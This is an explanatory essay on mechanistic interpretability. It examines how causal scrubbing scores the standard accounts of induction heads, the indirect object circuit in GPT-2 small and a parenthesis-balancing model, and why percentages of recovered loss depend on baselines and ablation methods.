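The three-token hypothesis left about 24% of the effect unexplained on tokens chosen because induction helps there, but about 54% on less common tokens that had already appeared in the text. Adding the routes that parroting needs raised the overall score from 55% to 73.5%. This increase is good evidence that the head copies without matching, although more than a quarter of the effect remained unexplained.

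### Was the original account wrong?

Redwood concluded that the standard account was "quite incorrect" for these heads. Buck Shlegeris went further in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a debate about the value of the field. He claimed that there are no induction heads, if the term means heads that the induction hypothesis explains well, and suggested that the hypothesis might be less than 1% of an explanation.

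Neel Nanda thought that figure far too low and asked how much better the model would do if you replaced the heads with a short program that does strict induction, instead of mean-ablating them. Shlegeris guessed that the program would recover 10–20% of the loss. Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, found this plausible given the causal scrubbing results, but expected small attention-only models to score far above 1%. These were estimates, and they varied from 1% to 20% depending on what was measured.

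Nanda, who co-wrote the 2021 paper with Elhage, also said it showed that some heads sometimes do strict induction and that the algorithm can be found in their weights, but not that the heads do nothing else. Nanda expected many variants, including heads that match longer sequences or deal with oddities of the tokeniser. Nanda thought the important point was that language models contain recognisable structure at all, when they might have been incomprehensible.

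In an online exchange, Shlegeris cited the causal scrubbing results as evidence that induction heads also do an unknown amount of other work. Chris Olah, a co-discoverer of induction heads, replied that describing one function imprecisely is different from overlooking a second, unrelated function. For example, we might think a neuron detects golden retrievers, then find that it responds to floppy ears on several breeds of dog. Our description was wrong, but the neuron still has only one function. Olah thought Redwood had refined the description of induction heads in this way. Shlegeris then agreed that the scrubbing results probably didn't bear on whether the heads have several functions.

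Olah also pointed out that the 2021 paper had presented the two-head circuit as the "minimal way" to build an induction head. In that paper, Elhage and colleagues did write that induction heads can be more complicated, and that some models develop a first-layer head that looks further back than the previous token. Redwood's result doesn't seem to have surprised experts. When Redwood described the experiment to some of the researchers who wrote the 2022 follow-up paper on induction heads and asked them to guess the scores, their guesses were roughly right.

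This defence works for the general account, but less well for the model that Elhage and colleagues analysed. They wrote that its induction heads drew on only one first-layer head, and only through their keys. They later found that a software bug had distorted the measurement behind this claim. According to their correction, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Redwood's second refinement had fixed the same kind of omission in a different model. So the original work did wrongly claim, for one model, that nothing else mattered.

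The two-head circuit is still a real mechanism, and models can learn it in a very clean form. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trained a transformer on an artificial task that requires only matching and copying. As the loss dropped, the first-layer heads became previous-token heads and the second-layer heads became induction heads, as the account predicts. However, this evidence came from attention patterns and scores based on them, and Redwood's heads had also had textbook attention patterns. Attention is only part of what a head does. When *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) searched for the training examples that promote induction, the search worked less well if it measured only whether a head attended to the right token, not what it copied.

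*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the two kinds of head as sufficient for induction in a small two-layer model, and adds that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models. The claim of sufficiency is compatible with Redwood's result if it means that the circuit can perform induction, but wrong if it means that the circuit accounts for most of what trained induction heads contribute on web text. In Redwood's model, which also had only two layers, the standard connections accounted for about a third of that contribution.

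Whether these heads have more than one job depends partly on how broadly we define the job. Olah regarded induction heads as a type of copying head, so some general copying was no surprise. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treated matching and copying as largely separate, which makes parroting a second function of the same head. Similar borderline cases exist in other models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Few heads were among the strongest of both kinds, but in most of the models, the top heads of one kind ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the measure for the other. The two roles are therefore mostly distinct but not cleanly divided between heads.

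## Why did a circuit scored at 87% fall to 50% or 22% under causal scrubbing?

The circuit Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small explains how a real language model performs a complete task. By their measure, it accounted for 87% of the model's performance. Alexandre Variengien, a co-author, later tested the same circuit with causal scrubbing and got 50% in one run and 22% in another.

### The task and the circuit

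In the indirect object task, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". John is the subject and Mary the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small's logit difference, the indirect object's logit minus the subject's, averages 3.56 on these prompts, and the indirect object has the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The logit difference compares only the two names. When all possible next words are counted, the model gives the right name an average probability of only 49%.

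The explanation is a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues attributed it to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, each at a particular position in the prompt:

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and register the repetition |
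| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and pass on a similar signal |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the final "to", read this signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the regular name movers stop working |

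The signal from the S-inhibition heads is mostly about position. By replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts, Wang and colleagues arrived at a rough formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when it is correct and −1 when it points to the other name. The name signal is 0 when it comes from an unrelated name. The model therefore relies more on where the repeated name first appeared than on which name it was.

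To score the circuit, the researchers kept these heads at these positions and replaced the output of every other head with its average over prompts containing three names, none repeated. They left all the MLP layers running. The logit difference fell by 0.46, or 13%, which gives the score of 87%.

The choice of reference prompts made a large difference. In an earlier version of the study, the team averaged over the task's own prompts and found that knocking out the duplicate-token and induction heads had little effect. Those averages no longer identified the repeated name but still contained the information that some name had occurred twice.

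The 87% score also doesn't measure how much of the mechanism the circuit contains, because a circuit can score higher with parts missing. Wang and colleagues compared the full circuit with a cruder one of 13 heads, which had no negative or backup name movers. The smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did. This is probably because negative name movers lower the logit difference, so leaving them out raises a circuit's score.

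### Variengien's two runs

Variengien used two prompts at a time, the real one and a second from the same template with different random names. The routes named in the hypothesis carried the real prompt, and all other routes carried the second. As in the induction-head experiment, this tested only which routes matter, not the three-step algorithm or the claims about what each head computes, so errors in those claims can't explain the low scores.

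In the first run, only the circuit's attention heads received the real prompt, at the positions the paper gives and through the query, key and value connections it describes. Variengien let every MLP along these routes receive it too, because the paper had not studied the MLPs. The average logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the original.

The second run allowed only direct connections between the circuit's heads, so a signal could no longer pass through an MLP on its way from one head to the next. The name movers' keys and values had to come from the first MLP layer, at the positions of "Mary" and the first "John". Earlier in the circuit, this run was more generous than the first. It allowed every route from the prompt, through any head or MLP, to:

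- the queries of the S-inhibition, duplicate-token and induction heads
- the keys and values of the duplicate-token heads
- the values of the previous-token heads

The average logit difference was 0.83, or 22% of the original. Since the second run was stricter mainly about MLPs in the middle of the circuit, those MLPs probably carry much of the signal between heads. Wang and colleagues had already found that the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, although removing any one of them usually does little harm.

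The results varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the first run and 64 in the second. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each average is only about 6 points, so the difference between the runs is probably real. If the results roughly followed a bell curve, the scrubbed model preferred the wrong name on about a fifth of the prompts in the first run and more than a third in the second. The intact model does so less than 1% of the time. Variengien couldn't explain the variation but suspected that different names activate different structures in the model.

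### Heads, routes and replacement values

Variengien gave two reasons for the gap between these scores and the original 87%. One is that resampling does more damage here than averaging. The other is that causal scrubbing keeps selected routes, whereas the original test kept whole heads. Consider two ways in which an induction head's output can reach the answer:

```
Listed:    induction head → S-inhibition head → name mover → answer
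Unlisted:  induction head → name mover → answer
```

The explanation includes only the listed route. In the original test, however, the induction head's real output stayed in the residual stream at the second "John", where any later head could read it. A name mover that attended to that position received it directly. Causal scrubbing blocks this shortcut by giving each route its own copy of the input.

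| Type of route | Input in the original test | Input in causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Listed route | Real prompt | Real prompt |
| Unlisted route between two heads in the circuit | Real prompt | Prompt with other names |
| Route through a head outside the circuit | Average over three-name prompts | Prompt with other names |

The last row shows how the replacement values differ. An average over many prompts indicates little more than that some name occurred, while a head's output on a prompt about Alice and Bob carries specific information about the wrong people. The logit difference compares only Mary with John, so a higher logit for "Alice" does not by itself lower the score. The score presumably falls because stray signals change what later heads attend to.

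The test could have been even stricter. If the replacement prompts kept both the template and the order of the names, the unlisted routes still carried the correct position signal, which is the stronger of the two signals.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) supports the point about resampling. It retested the 26 heads, keeping whole heads throughout and changing only the replacement values. The circuit scored 95.6% with averages and 64.4% with resampling from three-name prompts. This 31-point drop is close to the 37-point drop from the original score to Variengien's first run. Resampling alone could therefore explain most of that first drop, though the comparison is rough because the 2026 paper set 0% at the performance of an empty circuit and used different replacement prompts.

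In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested the circuit by cutting individual connections instead of whole heads. The scores rose, even though this method removes the direct shortcut from the induction head to the name mover. With mean ablation at the circuit's specified positions, the median score was well over 100%. Connections outside the circuit can evidently hurt performance as well as help it.

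Causal scrubbing is stricter than that test, because that test lets a connection pass on everything its source received, by whatever route. The 2024 study didn't test complete routes, because there are too many. Its result therefore doesn't contradict Variengien's explanation, but it shows that a stricter test doesn't always produce a lower score.

### Does resampling exaggerate the damage?

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can do harm. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or gives it a contradictory mixture that never occurred in training. They argue that a measure of a component's importance should count only the harm from deletion.

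Their solution, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. This constant carries no information about the current prompt, so any extra damage from another method must come from spoofing. For the median component on the indirect object task, optimal ablation did 17.7% as much damage as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this accounting, spoofing causes over 80% of the damage from resampling a typical component.

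Optimal ablation also makes the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand look much better. Li and Janson searched for circuits whose predictions stay as close as possible to the full model's. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the one found by hand. Under the other methods, smaller circuits had 84–85% less loss than it did. Li and Janson think it more likely that those methods give inaccurate results than that such a carefully studied circuit is so far from the best.

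This is a good argument about importance, but causal scrubbing tests whether a component is irrelevant. If a head is irrelevant, replacing its output with its normal output on any other prompt should be harmless. If its output on a prompt about Alice makes the model's prediction worse, then later components use that head, and an explanation without it is incomplete. Optimal ablation can hide such omissions because it uses the constants that help the circuit most.

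Zhang and colleagues found signs of this on prompts where GPT-2 small picks the wrong name. With averages, the 26-head circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right but reproduced only 15.2% of its errors. With optimal ablation, the circuit scored 90.6% overall but reproduced 10% of the errors. With resampling, it reproduced 40.6% of the errors but also made more mistakes of its own.

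Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts and added 63 head-position pairs, which raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts. Agreement on correct answers barely changed. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced what the added heads read from a word like "bone" with what they would have read from "snack", the circuit again predicted the correct name on 107 of 137 prompts. One of the original paper's authors had suspected a similar effect in an online discussion, since "gave a bone to" might be followed by a dog, whereas "gave a kiss to" calls for a person.

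Under resampling, the larger circuit's agreement on correct answers also rose, from 91.4% to 97.7%. So at least part of the smaller circuit's lower score probably came from a real omission. The improvement isn't conclusive, because each head added to the circuit also leaves one fewer resampled head feeding false information into the model.

### How serious is the low score?

The results lowered Variengien's opinion of the explanation, but not enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims. Variengien thought the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of routes for describing how GPT-2 small achieves its high logit difference, but that many more routes matter and nobody has a concise description of them.

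Lawrence Chan, who was lead author on the causal scrubbing write-up, admired the paper but was more critical of the circuit. Chan cited Variengien's runs as evidence that the circuit is "importantly incomplete" and that tests on whole heads can miss such gaps. Chan added that the researchers could hardly have known this, because their work helped inspire causal scrubbing. A more general concern was that a high percentage can hide a large loss of capability.

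Chan also thought the circuit was probably overfitted to the average logit difference, where results that are too high on some prompts can cancel those that are too low on others. According to Chan, the circuit does poorly if we average the absolute gap on each prompt instead. Chan still considered the average logit difference the right measure for this task, arguing that an explanation of good performance needn't account for noise.

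The 2024 retest supports the first half of this criticism. The circuit's score varied widely between prompts. A few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent, which happens when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. But the middle half of the scores was also widely spread.

Zhang and colleagues traced many of GPT-2 small's errors to particular heads and words, which makes these mismatches harder to dismiss as noise. The model gets under 1% of the prompts wrong, so a circuit can fail to reproduce those errors with almost no effect on the average. But a researcher who wants to predict the model's failures needs the heads involved, even if one who wants to know why it succeeds may not.

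I think Chan is right that the circuit is incomplete in important ways, and Variengien comes close to conceding this by concluding that many more routes matter. But the runs are evidence against the list of routes, not against the roles Wang and colleagues assigned to the heads.

### The same circuit under other tests

The 87% was itself only one of many possible scores. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* varied the original test and found that:

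- Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, though the difference was statistically significant only when the test removed whole heads.
- Ablating at every position in the prompt, not only at specified ones, lowered the score.
- The score was higher when the subject came first in the opening clause, as in "John and Mary … John", than when it came second.
- The score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages.
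- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a much higher score than dividing one average by the other.

Some combinations produced scores above 100% and others scores below 0%. The study concludes that the ablation method partly defines the task. If we replace activations with zeros, the circuit must include whatever makes the model output a name at all, but averages over similar prompts preserve the information that the output should be a name, so the circuit only has to include what determines which name it is.

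The choice of method can also change which circuit looks best. Zhang and colleagues compared the hand-made circuit with circuits found by three automated methods, which select individual connections:

| Circuit | Size | Mean ablation | Resampling | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 95.6% | 64.4% | 90.6% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 116.7% | 88.7% | 86.9% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 98.7% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
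| Edge Pruning | About 260 connections | 148.6% | 100.2% | 97.1% |

The Edge Pruning circuit is furthest from the full model under mean ablation and closest under resampling. The comparison is unfair because the researchers selected the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits partly for their resampling scores. Still, a circuit that matches the average under one method can differ from it by almost half under another.

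The size of the circuit depends just as much on the standard we set. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found that, in a model with ordinary fine-tuning, a circuit needed 4,000 connections to reach 90% of the performance on this task and 16,000 to reach 95%. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) found that about 20% of the original circuit's connections were unnecessary, even though the circuit also leaves too much out.

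A circuit can be far smaller if it only has to control the answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the fewest heads that do this. They replaced a set of heads' outputs with outputs from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed to match that prompt. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of three heads was enough to change the answer this way more than 90% of the time. Two heads were enough in each of five models with the same architecture, trained from different random starting points. These heads carry the answer, but other parts of the model must still compute it.

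### Where the three-step algorithm fails

The scores so far are for prompts in which only one name repeats. If both names repeat, the algorithm discards both and has no answer. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small picked the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. The repetition clearly interfered, as expected from the algorithm, but the model still usually got the answer right.

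Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on similar prompts:

| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit did better than the full model on prompts that the circuit's supposed algorithm can't solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test, which keeps the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John" and replaces their outputs with averages everywhere else. Information about the repeated "Mary" never reaches the S-inhibition heads, so the circuit always suppresses "John". In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the repeated "Mary"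 and the repeated "John".

When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these prompts, they found all the original heads again and some additional connections. The overlap in connections was 92% when "Mary" appeared twice and 85% when she appeared three times. The explanation has largely the right heads but lists too few routes between them, which fits Variengien's results.

An experiment posted online in August 2026 repeated a name less obtrusively. It compared prompts in which John and Mary went to "Mary Park" with prompts in which they went to somewhere like "Cedar Park". Across 128 matched pairs, the logit difference was only 0.23 lower on average with "Mary Park", and accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. The duplicate-token heads responded to the second "Mary" about as strongly as to a repeated subject, but the S-inhibition heads still attended mostly to the second "John".

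Detecting a repeated name is therefore not enough to suppress it, contrary to the second step of the algorithm. The result fits better with the circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads read the signal at the subject's second mention. The post measured attention but didn't intervene on the heads, so it doesn't show why they didn't attend to the park.

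## What does a percentage of recovered loss mean?

The 35% score for the account of induction heads can't be compared directly with the 50% score for the indirect object circuit, because each percentage depends on what the researchers counted as 0%. Redwood's results for its parenthesis model show how much this choice matters. They include the raw losses and the share of correct answers alongside the percentages, so we can work out what the scores would have been on other scales.

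### The parenthesis experiment

The model is a transformer with three layers and two attention heads in each. It receives a string of up to 40 parentheses and classifies it as balanced, like "(())()", or unbalanced. Redwood's explanation was that the model does something close to the following. Go through the string from right to left, adding 1 to the nesting depth at each ")" and subtracting 1 at each "(". The string is balanced if it passes two tests:

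- **Equal count:** the depth is back at 0 at the left end. "())" fails this test because it has one closed parenthesis too many.
- **Nesting depth:** the depth never falls below 0 along the way. "())(" has two of each kind but fails this test, because nothing closes its last parenthesis.

The model computes proportions instead of keeping a running count. For each position, a head in the first layer computes the share of parentheses from there to the end of the string that are open. For the string to be balanced, this share must be exactly half for the whole string and no more than half for any shorter stretch at the end. MLP layers turn these shares into yes-or-no results, which the three heads described earlier carry to the position where the model gives its answer. Two of these heads carry the result of the equal-count test, and one carries the result of the nesting-depth test.

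On randomly generated strings, the intact model is almost always right and has a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling the labels raises the loss to 4.30. Redwood first tested the claim that these three heads pass on the results of the two tests and that nothing else reaches the output directly, which recovered 88% of the loss. The researchers then added that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an open parenthesis, and the score rose to 93%. Adding further detail about where all three heads get their information lowered the score to 72%, which corresponds to a loss of 1.22.

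A reader couldn't tell from the 88% figure that a check was missing. A string that starts with ")" can't be balanced, but it usually also fails the equal-count test, so the two descriptions of the heads rarely give different results. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing barely penalises an explanation for confusing highly correlated features.

Another score of 88% came from a hypothesis in which the first two heads rely on the first-layer head's output. When Redwood replaced that output with the head's output on a random string, the score was still 84%. Only four points depended on the part of the hypothesis about the first-layer head, which can't be seen from the 88% alone.

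The nesting-depth claim had the opposite problem, because small errors in it greatly reduced the percentage of loss recovered. The claim allows the third head's input at each position to come from a different string, as long as that string passes the test at that position. But some of these strings fail the test at other positions, and traces of the failure can reach the position that passed. A single trace may be enough to make the head signal that the string is unbalanced. If each replacement had a 2% chance of carrying a trace, a string of 40 parentheses would have a 55% chance of a false alarm. The first version of the claim recovered 77% of the loss.

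Redwood raised this to 84% in two ways. The first improved the explanation by describing the first-layer head's proportions more accurately, since the head also pays some attention to earlier positions. The second split the third head's input at each position into several terms and drew each from a different string, which diluted the stray signals. Redwood considered this second improvement unjustified. The hypothesis also permits drawing the terms together, which brings the score back to 77%. The second increase was therefore a side effect of the sampling rather than the result of a better explanation.

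The final 72% came from testing the detailed claims about all three heads together. Redwood noted that the loss in this test, 1.22, is about the sum of the losses when the two sets of details were tested separately, 0.53 and 0.68. But each of those already includes the 0.30 lost under the simpler hypothesis, so the details added only 0.23 and 0.38. If these increases had simply added up, the combined loss would have been 0.91, so the errors evidently made each other worse.

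### A constant guess scores 87%

Only 26% of the strings in the test are balanced. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of

−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) = 0.573

On Redwood's scale, this is (4.30 − 0.573) ÷ (4.30 − 0.0003), or 87% of the loss recovered. The program contains no information about parentheses, yet it scores higher than the final explanation, which recovers 72%.

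The scrubbed model classifies 82% of the strings correctly, whereas always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. Its loss is worse despite its better answers because log loss is very high for confident mistakes. The intact model is nearly certain of every answer. With shuffled labels, 39% of its answers are wrong, and its average loss of 4.30 amounts to about 11 nats per mistake, which means it gives the correct label a probability of around 1 in 60,000. This average loss is the zero point for the percentage recovered, and it is so poor that even a cautious guess scores well above zero.

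The zero point also depends on the model's confidence. If further training doubled the model's logits without changing any of its answers, the shuffled loss would roughly double, and the constant guess would score 93% instead of 87%.

The table shows how Redwood's hypotheses would have scored if the constant guess had been the baseline:

| Hypothesis or comparison | Loss | Correct answers | Score if 0% is shuffled labels | Score if 0% is the constant guess |
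|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three heads, two tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% | 9% |
| Also checks the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| Details of the first two heads | 0.53 | 87% | 88% | 8% |
| Details of the third head | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
| Details of all three heads | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 74% | 87% | 0% |
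| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 61% | 0% | −651% |

Both scales rank the hypotheses in the same order, but they make the improvement look different in size. Going from 88% to 93% looks like a small refinement, while going from 9% to 48% looks like a breakthrough.

Redwood's researchers raised the comparison with a constant guess themselves in a comment under their results, and said they probably should have included it in the write-up. They still considered the explanation meaningful. Resampling preserves the usual spread of the activations, so the scrubbed model stays about as confident as before even when its information is bad. They expected the scrubbed model to do much better than a constant guess after a simple recalibration, which rescales its confidence to match how often it is right.

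We can check part of this with the published accuracy. If we kept the scrubbed model's answers but assigned each a confidence of 82%, the loss would fall from 1.22 to about 0.47, which beats the constant guess by only 18%. A recalibration that also used the differences in the model's confidence between strings might do better. Tao Lin, who wrote the research software, wasn't opposed to measuring models that do worse than "rocks", but thought nobody else would care about such numbers without very extensive justification.

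Redwood used shuffled labels because it wanted to explain why the model makes the guesses it does, and a constant guess doesn't explain that. No set of swaps between the model's confident outputs would turn it into one that always outputs 26%. So the constant guess isn't a rival hypothesis, but it is a good check on whether a loss is impressive. The final explanation doesn't beat the constant guess on loss but does on accuracy. This suggests that it captures a good deal of how the model sorts strings, though not enough to keep the scrubbed model's confidence calibrated.

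### Why the percentages aren't comparable

In the induction experiment, 0% meant scrambling only the two induction heads, and the whole scale covered a loss difference of 0.053, compared with 4.30 for the parenthesis model. If Redwood had set 0% using shuffled labels there too, and the shuffled loss had been just 1, the standard account would have scored 96% instead of 35%. The real shuffled loss was probably higher, which would have raised the score further. The scores of 35% and 72% therefore don't show that Redwood understood the parenthesis model twice as well as the induction heads.

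Variengien's 50% and 22% for the indirect object circuit are on a third scale, the share of the original logit difference, where 0% means the model favours neither name on average.

For an explanation of a few components, the narrow baseline is more informative. A baseline with shuffled labels would give the explanation credit for everything the rest of the model does, which it doesn't explain. But the narrow baseline makes the percentage sensitive to tiny changes in loss, so the percentage should be reported with the raw losses.

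### How a high score can flatter an explanation

Lawrence Chan gave an example for language models. Suppose random performance has a loss of 10 nats, the intact model has a loss of 2.1, and the scrubbed model has a loss of 2.6. The explanation recovers

(10 − 2.6) ÷ (10 − 2.1) = 93.7%

A loss of 2.6 may be no better than that of a model a hundredth or even a thousandth of the size, even though the percentage recovered looks excellent.

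Most of the drop in loss from 10 to 2.1 is easy to achieve. A model gets much of it by learning which words are common and which tend to follow each other, and much of the difference between a large model and a small one is in the last fraction of a nat. If we set 0% at a small model's loss of 3, the same explanation would recover only 44%.

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features each. A common test inserts the rewritten activations into the model and measures how much of the model's performance remains. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a language model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Papers still often reported high percentages of loss recovered, because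 they defined 0% as the loss after setting all the activations at that layer to zero.

Bushnaq suggested converting the loss into the amount of compute needed to train an equally good model. The conversion reflects how much harder it is to lower the loss from 2.0 to 1.5 than from 5.0 to 4.5. It would also make Chan's 93.7% much less impressive. One respondent objected that it is often hard to find the right curve relating compute to loss, and preferred to report the plain change in loss. That change doesn't depend on a baseline, but readers still need to know the original loss to judge how serious it is.

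Even on a reliable scale, a score doesn't show whether an explanation has found anything unless we know what a worthless explanation would get. Aitchison (2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary language models with others trained on models with random weights. In many settings, the two groups had similar reconstruction scores and automated interpretability ratings, even though a random model has learned nothing. These scores measure something different from causal scrubbing, but the same kind of comparison is useful there too. Redwood made one for a single claim by randomising the first-layer head's output.

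### Shlegeris's second thoughts

A few months after the experiments came out, Buck Shlegeris commented on Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret about the research was thinking the numbers were easy to interpret. He no longer knew whether they were good or bad, or whether they meant that the explanations were basically wrong or mostly right with some minor factors missing. Tao Lin and others had repeatedly made this point.

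If the scores had been around 95%, Shlegeris would have been inclined to call the explanations basically correct. They were much lower, so Shlegeris settled on "partially correct" and asked how useful such explanations are. Shlegeris found it plausible that they are good enough for making AI systems safe, but also that they are "so wrong as to be basically useless". Shlegeris had first taken the results to show that the explanations were seriously incomplete, and later became less certain without defending the explanations.

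Chan's example suggests that even recovering 95% of the loss would not have been enough to judge the explanation. Whether such a score is good depends on the baseline and on how much the unrecovered loss matters for the intended use.

Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or telling apart two mechanisms that produce the same answer. Researchers would still use the causal scrubbing score while searching for an explanation, then test the result on such a task. Similarly, developers train a language model to reduce its loss on web text but also judge it by whether it writes plausible text. In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers, "by a pretty large margin".

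### Average loss, individual losses or outputs?

All of these scores compare average losses, which can hide large differences between groups of inputs. Under the simplest hypothesis about the parenthesis model, the scrubbed model had a loss of 0.25 on unbalanced strings but 1.31 on balanced ones. Adding the check on the first parenthesis reduced these to 0.18 and 0.65. Most of the improvement was on balanced strings, because the test could no longer replace their activations with ones from strings like ")(()", which the heads had marked as unbalanced because they start with a closed parenthesis.

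In the first version of the nesting-depth claim, the loss on balanced strings was 3.61, compared with 1.35 for the constant guess. A reader who saw only the 77% would not know that the scrubbed model had become heavily biased towards answering "unbalanced".

Averages can also hide a change completely, as in the network whose sums were always 2 too high. In another example, from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a model receives two bits and should output 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It always outputs the first bit, so it is right on 00 and 10 and wrong on 01 and 11. The hypothesis being tested is that only the second bit matters, which is false. The test therefore replaces the first bit at random, and the scrubbed model is right half the time on every input, so the average error is 0.5 both before and after scrubbing.

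The study counts this as 100% of the loss recovered. Strictly, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, because the model was no better than shuffled labels to begin with. Averaging the absolute change in error on each input instead gives 0.5, which reveals that the hypothesis is false.

As another solution, commenters on the study discussed choosing the most damaging swaps that a hypothesis permits instead of random ones. For the network that is always 2 too high, the worst swap under the false hypothesis turns a final −1 into +1 and leaves a final +1 alone. The average error rises from 2 to 3, so with the study's shuffled baseline of 6, the score falls from 100% to 75%. But a worst case may be a poorer measure of how wrong a hypothesis is, since one rare but harmful swap could dominate the result.

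Comparing losses on individual examples still leaves out part of what a language model does. Suppose the model gives "mat" a probability of 50%, "sofa" 40% and "roof" 10%, while the scrubbed model swaps the probabilities of "sofa" and "roof". If the next word in the text is "mat", both models have the same loss. To detect the difference, we have to compare the outputs directly, for example with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the distributions are the same, and here it is about 0.42 nats.

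KL divergence also counts the random noise that average loss ignores, so the right measure depends on what the explanation is for. Average loss is enough to explain why a model performs well overall, but predicting particular answers requires comparing losses on individual examples or, better, outputs. The test already computes the loss on each example, so reporting those changes alongside the average takes almost no extra work. Redwood's researchers later began looking at losses on individual examples too.

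KL divergence doesn't solve the problem of scale, however. Bushnaq argued that the same divergence probably reflects much more damage in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. If we destroyed 95% of GPT-4's circuits, the remaining 5% might still predict most common tokens roughly correctly, so the outputs might not change much. Destroying the same share of GPT-2's circuits could change its outputs far more.

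## Are components with several functions penalised unfairly?

Causal scrubbing lowers a hypothesis's score for what it leaves out, which seems most unfair when the omission is another function of the same component. Suppose a neuron responds to both French text and chess notation, and a researcher correctly works out how the model uses it for French. The hypothesis doesn't mention chess, so causal scrubbing replaces the neuron's chess information with that from a random text. The model then gets worse at predicting chess moves, and the hypothesis gets a low score even though its account of the French function is true.

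Researchers call a component with several unrelated functions polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which is one explanation of it. In superposition, a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") than it has neurons.

Superposition causes interference, which is the unwanted signal a model picks up from other features when it reads off one of them. For example, a two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions. A model can represent three features there by placing their directions 120 degrees apart, but when it reads off one feature, it also picks up −0.5 times each of the others. If the features are rarely active together, interference is rare, and the model uses one fewer dimension.

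### One neuron, two variables

Redwood Research worked through the smallest possible case. A model receives two independent variables, x₁ and x₂, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It should output a weighted sum of their squares, but it has only one neuron, which squares a weighted sum of the variables:

target = a·x₁² + b·x₂²

output = (c·x₁ + d·x₂)²

The task fixes a and b, and training sets c and d. If a and b are similar and the variables are usually zero with occasional large values, the neuron learns to represent both variables to some degree.

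To see why, let a and b both be 1, and let each variable be zero on 90% of inputs and otherwise +3.16 or −3.16, so that its square is 10. If the neuron handles only x₁, its output is too low by 10 whenever x₂ isn't zero. That happens on 10% of inputs, so the average squared error is 10. If the neuron handles both variables with c = d = 1, it makes a mistake only when both are nonzero. The error is then 20 in one direction or the other, but this happens on just 1% of inputs, so the average squared error is 4. (Slightly smaller weights would do a little better.)

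A hypothesis that the neuron tracks x₁ and nothing else matters would do badly here. Redwood's solution is to multiply out the square:

output = c²·x₁² + d²·x₂² + 2cd·x₁x₂

Each of the first two terms is useful for one of the variables, and the last term is interference. The hypothesis explains the useful terms and treats the interference as unimportant, so the test replaces the interference with its value on another random input.

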